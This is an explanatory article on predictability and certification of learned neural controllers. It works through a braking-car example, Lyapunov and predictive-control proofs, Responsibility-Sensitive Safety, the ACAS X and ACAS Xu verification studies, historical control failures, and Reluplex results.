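# Predictability guarantees and certification of learned neural controllers

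## What a learned controller is and what it means to guarantee its behaviour

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off; an autopilot reads speed and attitude and moves the control surfaces many times a second. Engineers traditionally derived controllers from equations of motion or wrote them as rules, and they could use the same equations to show beforehand how the machine would behave. They now also train controllers from data, mostly as neural networks, because a network can represent control strategies that are hard to derive by hand, but training does not provide a comparable proof. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes the result as a gap between expressiveness and certifiability, and a growing body of research is aimed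 at closing it. There is also the practical question of what evidence an authority should accept before such a controller flies an aircraft or drives a car.

### Plant, policy and loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, and the policy, or controller, is the function that maps measurements to commands. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to Åström and Murray's control textbook, defines a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle, so that each influences the other. If the cycle is broken, the system is open loop. Feedback lets a controller correct errors as they arise, but it can also make a stable plant unstable, and it carries sensor noise into the plant's motion. A policy that looks sensible in isolation may therefore behave badly when it is connected to the plant.

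A digital controller takes measurements at a fixed interval, computes a command after each one, and holds that command until the next measurement. A car at 20 m/s with an interval of 0.1 seconds travels 2 metres on each command.

To reason about the loop in advance, engineers need a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the present state and command. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the command. Substituting the policy $\pi$ for the command gives the closed loop, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$, a single function that maps each state to the next. The model $f$ may come from physics or from data. In one of the tutorial's examples, it is a small network with two layers of 16 units, whose output, multiplied by a time step of 0.1, gives the change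 in the state. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) likewise identifies a model from recorded data, then builds the controller and its proof on that model.

### A braking car

One small plant will serve throughout. A car is at distance $d$ from a fixed obstacle and moves towards it at speed $v$. The command is a deceleration $u$ between zero and the maximum the brakes can deliver, $b = 6$ m/s². Over one interval of length $\tau$ the state changes by

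$$d_{t+1} = d_t - v_t\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}u_t\tau^2, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - u_t\tau,$$

until the car stands still. Under full braking it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. At 20 m/s that is 400/12, or 33.3 metres; at 30 m/s it is 75.

The sampling interval matters here. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 33.4 metres from the obstacle, barely far enough to stop, and the policy coasts for one interval of 0.1 seconds. The car is then 31.4 metres away, and even with full braking it hits the obstacle at nearly 5 m/s.

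### What the network computes and how training sets it

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer adds up the results. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases.

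Two units are enough for a braking policy:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(v - 0.6d + 6) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - 0.6d).$$

The command is zero while the obstacle is far off, rises linearly as the car approaches, and levels out at 6. At 20 m/s the car begins to brake at 43.3 metres and brakes fully from 33.3 metres. This policy stops the car in time for speeds up to 20 m/s and any distance from which a stop is still possible. The states with $v \le 20$ and $d \ge v^2/12$ form an invariant set, which means that the closed loop never leaves the set once inside it. At 30 m/s the policy starts braking only at 60 metres, but the car needs 75 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at more than 13 m/s.

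The weights in this example are chosen by hand. In practice an algorithm chooses them, and there are thousands or more. In imitation learning, engineers record what a skilled driver or an existing controller did in many states, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's commands and the recorded ones. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead learns from the results of its own actions, usually in a simulator. A reward function scores each outcome, for example with points for progress and a large penalty for a collision, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that scored better. Both methods usually improve average performance over the states visited during training. This average can hide rare failures, because a policy that crashes once in a million simulated runs scores almost as well as one that never crashes.

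An engineer cannot get the missing assurance by inspecting the weights either. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes the difficulty. In ordinary engineering, a designer derives each low-level requirement from a higher-level one and can explain the link. In a trained network, the low-level requirements are the algorithm itself, and its weights do not trace back to any higher-level requirement.

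### Determinism, predictability, safety and stability

People often run these four properties together, and arguments about learned controllers go wrong as a result.

The glossary of a 2024 concept paper by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, defines a system as deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. A trained network with fixed weights meets that definition, apart from numerical effects discussed below. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, a fixed algorithm that engineers can assess once before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

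Predictability is a stronger requirement than determinism. EASA defines it as the degree to which a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state is possible. For a guarantee, the forecast has to be a bound that holds over a whole set of inputs, for instance that the car brakes at no less than some stated rate at every speed up to 20 m/s and every distance under 30 metres. Determinism means only that rerunning a case will reproduce the result, so it provides no bound on neighbouring cases. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) makes the same point about "frozen" systems, in which almost imperceptible changes of input can produce abrupt changes of output.

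The braking policy shows how this can happen. Add three more units, so that the network subtracts

$$60\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(v-19.1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-19.2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-19.3)]$$

from the command. The extra term is exactly zero at every speed outside the narrow band from 19.1 to 19.3 m/s. At 19.2 it equals 6 and cancels full braking entirely. Engineers who test the network at every half metre per second will see nothing wrong. A test drive may miss the fault too: with commands every 0.1 seconds, a car that starts at 20 m/s and 33.4 metres passes through 19.4 and 18.8 m/s, steps over the band and stops. A car that starts at 19.8 m/s and 33 metres is in no worse a position, but its next speed is 19.2. There the command is zero, so the speed stays at 19.2 until the impact. Every one of these runs is perfectly repeatable.

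A finer grid of tests would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. Passing tests at two points establishes what happens between them only if there is a limit on how fast the function can change, and a finite set of test results cannot provide that limit. Grids also quickly become too large to test. With a hundred values for each state variable, the car needs 10,000 tests, but a drone with twelve state variables needs $10^{24}$. Trained networks may not contain spikes as neat as this one, but they can be similarly sensitive. EASA's glossary has an entry for evasion attacks, in which an attacker finds small changes of input that cause large changes of output.

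Safety and stability are properties of the closed loop. Safety means never entering a forbidden set of states, which for the car are those in which it reaches the obstacle while still moving. Stability means staying near a target state and usually returning to it after a disturbance. A controller meant to hold the car 2 metres short of a wall may be stable and still unsafe, if it overshoots by 3 metres before settling. One that never moves the car from its parking space is safe and does not bring it to its target at all. (EASA also speaks of the "stability of the model", meaning that small changes of input cause only small changes of output. That is a property of the network by itself, and the spike destroys it.)

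A proof about the network alone does not guarantee the behaviour of the control loop. Suppose someone proves that a policy always commands braking of at least 5.9 m/s² when the car is within 33.3 metres of an obstacle. A car that starts braking at exactly 5.9 m/s² from 20 m/s at 33.3 metres satisfies this bound but still hits the obstacle at about 2.6 m/s. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system with a neural component, concludes more generally that tools which verify a network in isolation cannot establish that a control system stays safe over time.

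### The general form of a guarantee

Nearly every proof about a learned controller has the same skeleton. It names a set $X$ of starting states, a set $W$ of possible disturbances such as gusts or sensor errors, a dynamics model $f$, and a specification $\varphi$, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. It then asserts:

$$\text{for all } x_0 \in X \text{ and all } w_0, w_1, \ldots \in W, \text{ if } x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t), \text{ then } (x_0, x_1, \ldots) \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

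A "for all" statement is false if it fails anywhere in $X$. The two-unit braking policy satisfies such a statement when $X$ contains speeds up to 20 m/s and distances of at least $v^2/12$. The statement becomes false if we extend $X$ to 30 m/s. It is also false if the network contains the spike, no matter how many test drives went well.

Computer scientists have long used a version of this form. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) starts from the traditional question of whether a model $M$ satisfies a property $P$, and explains that for control systems one adds a description of the environment $E$ to make the proof's assumptions explicit. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) apply this form to neural controllers. They assume that sensor noise and disturbances stay within known limits, without assuming how likely each value is. They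 then track the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can be in at a given step. Their specification requires the final reachable set to lie inside a goal region and every reachable set to avoid a forbidden region.

Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so Everett and colleagues compute over-approximations, which contain the true sets and may be larger. If an over-approximation doesn't touch the forbidden region, neither does the true set. If it does touch the region, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie outside the true set. A verifier, a program that checks claims in this way, is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Soundness is essential for safety because an unsound verifier can certify a controller that crashes, whereas an incomplete one only wastes time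 when it fails to reach an answer.

A valid proof can still fail to describe the real machine because of a flaw in the model, the specification or the implementation.

The proof holds only for the modelled car, and the model may be wrong. If the model assumes the brakes deliver 6 m/s² but they deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts braking 33.3 metres from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s.

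The specification may leave out what people wanted. A car that never sets off satisfies "never reach the obstacle". That specification also covers only the obstacle described in the state, so the claim doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out in front of the car. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists environment modelling, formal specification and system modelling among five main challenges for verifying systems that learn.

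That list does not include implementation as a separate item, and later work suggests that it should. A proof usually concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that even the order of additions matters. In double precision, rounding downwards, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from run to run, so a deployed network may not be strictly deterministic. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular order or precision of arithmetic triggers, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed versions' behaviour. These were deliberately rigged image-style classifiers, so the experiments show that the gap between the proof and the deployed behaviour can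 be arbitrarily large, but do not measure it for a controller trained in good faith. For such a controller, a safety margin may be enough to cover the rounding errors, but the proof must then include that margin. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have known limits, as a way to make proofs cover the deployed network.

### Certificates, certification and four views

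A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a property and that others can check. A Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory, proves stability. A barrier function, whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones, proves safety. For the braking car, $d - v^2/12$ can serve as a barrier function. Certification, by contrast, is an authority's approval of a product. In aviation, the applicant must show that equipment does its intended job and that the remaining risk from its possible failures is tolerable. A certificate may be part of the evidence. Regulators also ask for the conditions in which the evidence applies. EASA calls these the operational design domain, which covers the weather, places, times of day and other ranges for which the designers built the system. This domain is the practical counterpart of the sets $X$ and $W$.

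Engineers disagree about where the guarantee for a learned controller should come from. Some would build it in, using equations or explicit rules whose consequences they can work out before the machine runs. Others accept a neural policy and prove its properties afterwards, or train the policy and its certificate together so that the proof succeeds. A third group leaves the network unproved and adds a trusted component that overrides dangerous commands. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes such components for reinforcement learning, called "shields". Others would measure reliability, the probability that the system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, and accept a small enough risk in place of a proof.

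## Guarantees built in by design: model-based and rule-based control

Engineers who want to design the safety-critical loop from equations or explicit rules think a controller should be designed so that its guarantees can be proved. They choose a control law whose consequences they can derive, which spares them from having to work out what a trained function does between its test points. The assumptions behind a derivation are also explicit, such as the weakest braking a car can deliver, so engineers can measure each quantity separately. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, also argue against relying on miles driven, because the count has to restart after any change to the planning software in case the change has introduced a new failure. A proof about a rule, however, still applies to any new software that obeys the rule.

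### Lyapunov's direct method

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the direct method, which can show that a system settles at its target without solving its equations of motion. Solving them from every starting state is rarely possible. The method requires a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. $V$ can then never exceed its starting value, and as it shrinks to zero the state must approach the target.

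Take a car that should stop 2 metres short of a wall. Let $e$ be its position relative to the target in metres, negative before the target and positive beyond it, and let $v$ be its speed. The controller commands an acceleration of $-e - v$, which pulls the car towards the target and damps its motion. If the controller acts continuously, the closed loop is $\dot e = v$, $\dot v = -e - v$. Now try

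$$V = e^2 + ev + v^2 = \left(e + \tfrac{1}{2}v\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}v^2,$$

which is positive unless the car is standing at the target. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = 2ev + v^2 + e(-e-v) + 2v(-e-v) = -e^2 - ev - v^2 = -V.$$

So $V$ decays exponentially from any starting state, and the car settles. Nobody had to compute a trajectory.

The same function also proves that a car starting at rest within 1.7 metres of the target cannot hit the wall. Since $V$ never rises, the states with $V \le 3$ form an invariant set that includes these starting states, and $e$ never exceeds 2 metres in it. This bound is cautious. A car starting at rest 6 metres short of the target would overshoot by only about 1 metre, but $V$ is 36 at its starting point, so the argument does not cover it, though a different $V$ might.

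Finding $V$ is the hard part. For linear systems it reduces to solving a matrix equation, but no general method exists for nonlinear systems, so some researchers now train neural networks to represent $V$.

### The regulator and its margins

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) produces a control law and a Lyapunov function together. The engineer supplies a linear model and a cost that penalises deviation from the target and control effort. Solving a matrix equation gives the feedback law with the lowest total cost. That lowest cost, as a function of the starting state, is a Lyapunov function.

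The law also tolerates large errors in the actuator. For example, the plant $\dot x = x + u$ has one state, which moves away from zero without control. For the cost $\int (q x^2 + u^2)\,dt$ with $q > 0$, the optimal law is $u = -kx$ with $k = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$, so $k$ is more than 2 whatever the weight $q$. If the actuator delivers $m$ times the commanded effort, the closed loop becomes $\dot x = (1 - mk)x$, which is stable whenever $mk > 1$. Since $k > 2$, the loop is stable for any $m$ of at least one half, however large.

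More generally, *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives the regulator's gain margin as one half to infinity and its phase margin as 60 degrees, provided the cost has no term that multiplies state by command. Phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at the frequency where its gain is one. In the example, as $k$ approaches 2, 60 degrees corresponds to a delay of about 0.6 seconds. A digital controller has somewhat smaller margins, which approach these values as its sampling interval shrinks.

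### Predictive control

Neither of these laws takes account of limits. Brakes have a maximum force, and the regulator's formula may ask for more. Model predictive control, or MPC, deals with limits by planning. After each measurement the controller solves an optimisation problem over the next $N$ commands. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, use a version with quadratic costs; in general form it is

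$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + V_f(x_N)$$

subject to the dynamics $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, the limits on every state and command, and the requirement that $x_N$ lie in a terminal set $X_f$. The stage cost $\ell$ penalises distance from the target and effort. The controller applies only the first command of the plan, takes a new measurement, and solves the problem again.

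The terminal set rules out plans that look acceptable only because they end too soon. If the braking car is 21 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, a one-second plan can avoid the obstacle just by coasting, which covers 20 metres. But the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so a crash is already certain. The designer therefore requires every plan to end in a set where some simple backup law $\kappa_f$ can keep the state forever without breaking a limit. For the car, this set could be "at rest, short of the obstacle", with "hold the brake" as the backup law. A plan starting at 20 m/s must then cover at least 3.3 seconds, the time the car needs to stop.

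The terminal cost $V_f$ stands in for everything that happens after the plan ends. It must fall under the backup law by at least the stage cost of each step:

$$V_f\big(f(x,\kappa_f(x))\big) \le V_f(x) - \ell(x,\kappa_f(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \in X_f.$$

Suppose a feasible plan $u_0, \ldots, u_{N-1}$ takes the plant from $x_0$ to a state $x_N$ in the terminal set. The controller applies $u_0$ and, if the model is exact, the plant arrives at $x_1$ as predicted. The controller can then form a new feasible plan without optimising again, by dropping the first command and adding $\kappa_f(x_N)$ at the end. The remaining commands respect the limits because they did in the original plan, and the added one keeps the state in the terminal set. A feasible plan at the start therefore guarantees a feasible plan at every later step, a property known as recursive feasibility.

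Now compare costs. Write $J^*(x)$ for the cost of the best plan from $x$. The shifted plan costs

$$J^*(x_0) - \ell(x_0,u_0) + \big[\ell(x_N,\kappa_f(x_N)) + V_f(x_{N+1}) - V_f(x_N)\big],$$

and the condition on $V_f$ makes the bracket zero or negative. The best plan from $x_1$ costs no more than this one, so $J^*(x_1) \le J^*(x_0) - \ell(x_0,u_0)$. The optimal cost falls at every step until the plant reaches its target, so it is a Lyapunov function, even though nobody has written down a formula for it. The solver does not even have to find the true optimum each time. Any feasible plan no more expensive than the shifted one preserves the argument, and if the solver runs out of time the controller can use the shifted plan itself.

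This proof holds only if the model is exact. A gust of wind can push the plant off its plan, and the shifted plan may then break a limit. Tube methods extend the proof to disturbances with a known bound. The controller plans a central path for an undisturbed plant and adds a feedback law that pulls the real state back towards the path. Suppose the feedback halves the deviation at each step and a disturbance adds at most 0.1 metres. The deviation is then at most 0.1 metres after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it never exceeds 0.2, so the real state stays in a tube of that radius around the path. If the planned path keeps 0.2 metres clear of the obstacle and leaves enough spare braking for the feedback, the real car never touches the obstacle.

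Mayne, Kerrigan, van Wyk and Falugi extended the method to nonlinear plants in *Tube-based robust nonlinear model predictive control* (2011), replacing the simple feedback law with a second predictive controller. Robustness makes the controller more conservative. Larger disturbances need wider tubes, and if the disturbances are too large, no central path fits within the limits.

### A following distance with a proof

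Traffic is harder to put into equations because other drivers choose their own actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, concede that no car can rule out every accident. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it swerve into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is instead meant to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident. It turns the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas, starting from common-sense rules such as not hitting someone from behind.

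For that rule, consider the worst case. The car in front, at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes at its hardest, $a_{\max}$. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and may even be accelerating at up to $a$ during it. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ metres in that time and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. From then on it brakes at no less than $a_{\min}$, which the model takes to be weaker than $a_{\max}$. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car slows faster than the rear one, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. It is therefore enough to check the gap at the start and at the end. The rear car's total travel minus the front car's stopping distance gives

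$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2a_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max}},$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

In this example, both cars travel at 30 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres, which the rear car would cover in 2.6 seconds at 30 m/s.

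When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS prescribes a "proper response" in which the car accelerates no harder than $a$ during the response time, then brakes at $a_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, the formula ensures that no collision happens during it, and the period ends either with a safe gap or at a standstill. The rule also works in dense traffic without a joint calculation, because the car works out an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest one.

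*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to RSS. Its proofs use an invariant much like the one for the braking car, namely that the cars always keep enough distance to stop before colliding.

The guarantee depends on the assumed braking values. If the lead car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the formula requires 90 metres, and a car that keeps only 79 may hit the car ahead. Setting $a_{\max}$ to infinity would remove that risk, but the required distance would grow to 135 metres, as if every car ahead were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would severely disrupt normal traffic, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

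*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) questions whether fixed values can work. Safe distances on an icy hill and on flat, dry pavement differ so much that a single worst-case setting would produce a car few people would want to use. Conditions can also change for a car that has followed every rule. If it drives onto ice that cuts its braking from 4 to 1 m/s² while the lead car is already back on dry road, the minimum distance jumps from 79 to about 440 metres, and no proper response can make up the difference. The theorem still holds, but much of the safety problem becomes one of estimating friction, which a camera or a wheel sensor does imperfectly.

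### Checking the ACAS X tables

Can engineers apply proofs of this kind to a system that nobody designed for proof? ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA has developed for airliners, is a test of this. It tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. An optimisation algorithm computed its advice in advance, from probabilities of how aircraft move, and stored the results as a huge table of scores. (A variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, has a neural version.)

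In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the development team. They used geometry to define a safe region for each advisory, rather than trying to prove anything about the table directly. For example, if the pilot obeys "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the aircraft flies on or above a known curve, a parabola followed by a straight line. An intruder that stays clear of this curve, by 500 feet horizontally or 100 feet below, cannot come dangerously close. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They then compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion of its grid points.

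With a pilot reaction time of three seconds, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice fell outside its safe region although another advisory was provably safe. The other 97.7% were either safe or could not be made safe by any advisory, and the published total does not separate these cases. In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would pass each other's altitude safely. The table advises the pilot not to climb, and levelling off leads to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The team traced the fault largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the designers then set out to improve.

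Most counterexamples were less serious than this one, because the proof assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory for ever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for later corrections, which reduced the number of counterexamples from around 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how fast pilots react and how sharply they manoeuvre. In these remaining states, it may be too late to correct a bad first advisory.

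The proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line, that neither aircraft turns, and that the system knows every position exactly. ACAS X also interpolates between grid points, which can yield an advisory that none of the neighbouring points would give. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. Not every counterexample is dangerous, because some of the safe regions are smaller than they need to be. The comparison still gave the developers unexpected behaviour to study and many cases for stress tests, and the same safe regions can be used to check every later version of the table. The 2015 paper also proposes building the regions into ACAS X so that, where possible, the system replaces unproved advice with advice proved safe.

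### Where designed controllers have failed

The regulator's margins depend on the controller measuring every state variable. Real sensors usually measure only some of them, with noise. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator therefore adds a Kalman filter, which makes the best estimate of the full state from the measurements, and feeds that estimate to the optimal control law. Although the filter and the control law are each optimal, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) gives a counterexample showing that their combination has no guaranteed margins.

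His plant has two states and one measurement. The regulator's gain is set by $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$, where $q$ is the weight on deviations, and the filter's by $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the intensity of the disturbance. If the actuator delivers $m$ times the commanded effort, stability requires

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, both $d$ and $f$ equal 10, so an actuator 1% stronger than in the model makes the loop unstable. Larger weights shrink the margin towards zero. The design is still optimal for the exact model, and the proof is still correct. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG controller individually, and critics ask for much the same testing of trained networks.

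A controller that adjusts itself can also fail by going into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The third of NASA's X-15 rocket aircraft carried the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system that changed its own gains as the air grew thinner or denser and kept them close to instability to improve performance. On 15 November 1967, on that aircraft's 65th flight, arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the electrical system about a minute after launch. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the aircraft then drifted off heading and entered a spin, which *The X-15 3-65 Accident* places at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. It came out of the spin after three turns. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The loads broke the aircraft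 apart, and the pilot, Michael Adams, died.

Barshi and colleagues put much of the blame on an experiment that nobody had tested for the environment, and on ground controllers who kept telling Adams he looked good while fault indications accumulated. But they report that the MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Because the MH-96 had no proof of stability, the accident is stronger evidence against adaptation without a proof than against control from equations. It is also a warning for any controller that keeps learning in service.

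The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are harder for advocates of rule-based control to explain, because the logic involved was explicit and fixed. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, the crew would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The crews, facing several alarms at once, did not recover, and 346 people died in the two crashes. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded. The errors lay in the assumptions about the sensor and the crew.

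### Copying a proven controller into a network

Many engineers who favour guarantees by design are happy to use neural networks, usually for speed, as long as a designed controller supplies the guarantee. Hertneck and colleagues studied a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, where the controller must issue a new command every 0.1 seconds. Solving the predictive controller's optimisation took 0.71 seconds on average, while a network trained to copy the solutions took 3 milliseconds.

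A network trained to copy a controller never matches it exactly, so the proof must allow for the network's errors. Hertneck and colleagues treat the difference between the network's command and the original as a disturbance on the input, and design a tube-style predictive controller that tolerates disturbances up to a chosen size $\eta$. If the network stays within $\eta$ of the original, it is also stable and respects the same limits. They set $\eta$ at 0.0051, for a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2. An earlier method would have allowed an error of no more than $10^{-41}$, which no training could achieve. With their constants, tolerating even an error of 0.0051 shrinks the permitted range of states by about 27% over the 180 steps of the plan.

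They then trained a small network, with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 units, on 1.6 million solved examples, and simulated 34,980 trajectories from random starting states. On 99.87% of these, the network stayed within the tolerance from start to finish. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, turns this result into a guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC.

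That is weaker than the "for all" statement the original controller satisfies. Up to one starting state in a hundred may lie outside the guarantee, and this figure applies only to states drawn from the test distribution. Later work tries to close this gap. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) derives a bound on the copying error and changes the training so that the bound needs fewer samples. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) fixes the tolerance first, then selects data and trains the network so that it provably meets that tolerance, which would restore the full guarantee for the modelled plant.

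Neural networks that copy a predictive controller have already been tested in patients. An artificial pancreas reads a glucose sensor and sets an insulin pump, and some versions use predictive control. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot randomised crossover trial in which each participant used the neural network and the established predictive controller in random order. Participants' glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the predictive controller. It was below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low blood sugar, 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the predictive controller. The network needed one-sixth of the computation.

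A second pilot tested a network called AIDANET, which takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, six adults with type 1 diabetes spent a week on it and a week on their usual commercial systems. Average glucose was 161 mg/dL with the network and 168 with usual care. Because the commercial systems use other algorithms, this comparison is weak evidence of how closely the network copies the original algorithm. A retrospective check provides better evidence. It found that 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of insulin of the original algorithm's, with no difference when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

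The glucose results show how participants fared on each controller. Only the retrospective check compares the network's doses with the original controller's, and it covers only recorded data. Hertneck's argument, however, requires a limit on the copying error for every glucose history the system might meet, or at least for a known share of them. It also requires that the original controller's proof hold for the patient's own metabolism.

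## Proving properties of a trained network

Many computer scientists think that a proof about the trained network can establish the limit on copying error that Hertneck's argument requires. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed mathematical function made of sums, products and ReLUs. The weights determine its outputs over a whole region of inputs, regardless of how they were chosen. An engineer can train the network first, state exactly what it must do, and have a program either prove the statement or find an input that violates it.

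The two-unit braking policy is small enough to treat by hand. With $x = (v - 0.6d)/6$, its command is $6f(x)$, where

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

A ReLU unit is off when its input is negative and on otherwise. Below $x = -1$ both units are off and $f$ is 0. Between $-1$ and 0 only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is on, so $f$ equals $x + 1$. Above 0 both are on and $f$ is 1. The output therefore always stays between 0 and 1, and the policy never commands more than 6 m/s². This holds for every speed and distance, including untested ones.

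The same proof by cases would work for any ReLU network, because the network is linear within each on-off pattern. But a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and much of the research on verification is about how to avoid checking most of them.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft. Its advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. Its developers first stored a score for each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table's size raised concerns about memory in certified avionics hardware, so the developers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores.

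The replacement consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its inputs are the intruder's distance, bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each of the five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

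A program can check a table entry by entry, as Jeannin and colleagues did for ACAS X. A network also gives advice for all the inputs between those entries, and the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work cannot rule out a region of inputs where that advice is bad. Katz and colleagues therefore specified ten properties and tried to prove them with a new program, Reluplex. The times below are totals for the networks on which Reluplex finished.

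| | Situation and required advice | Networks | Result with Reluplex | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 h |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 h |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 h |
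| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 h |
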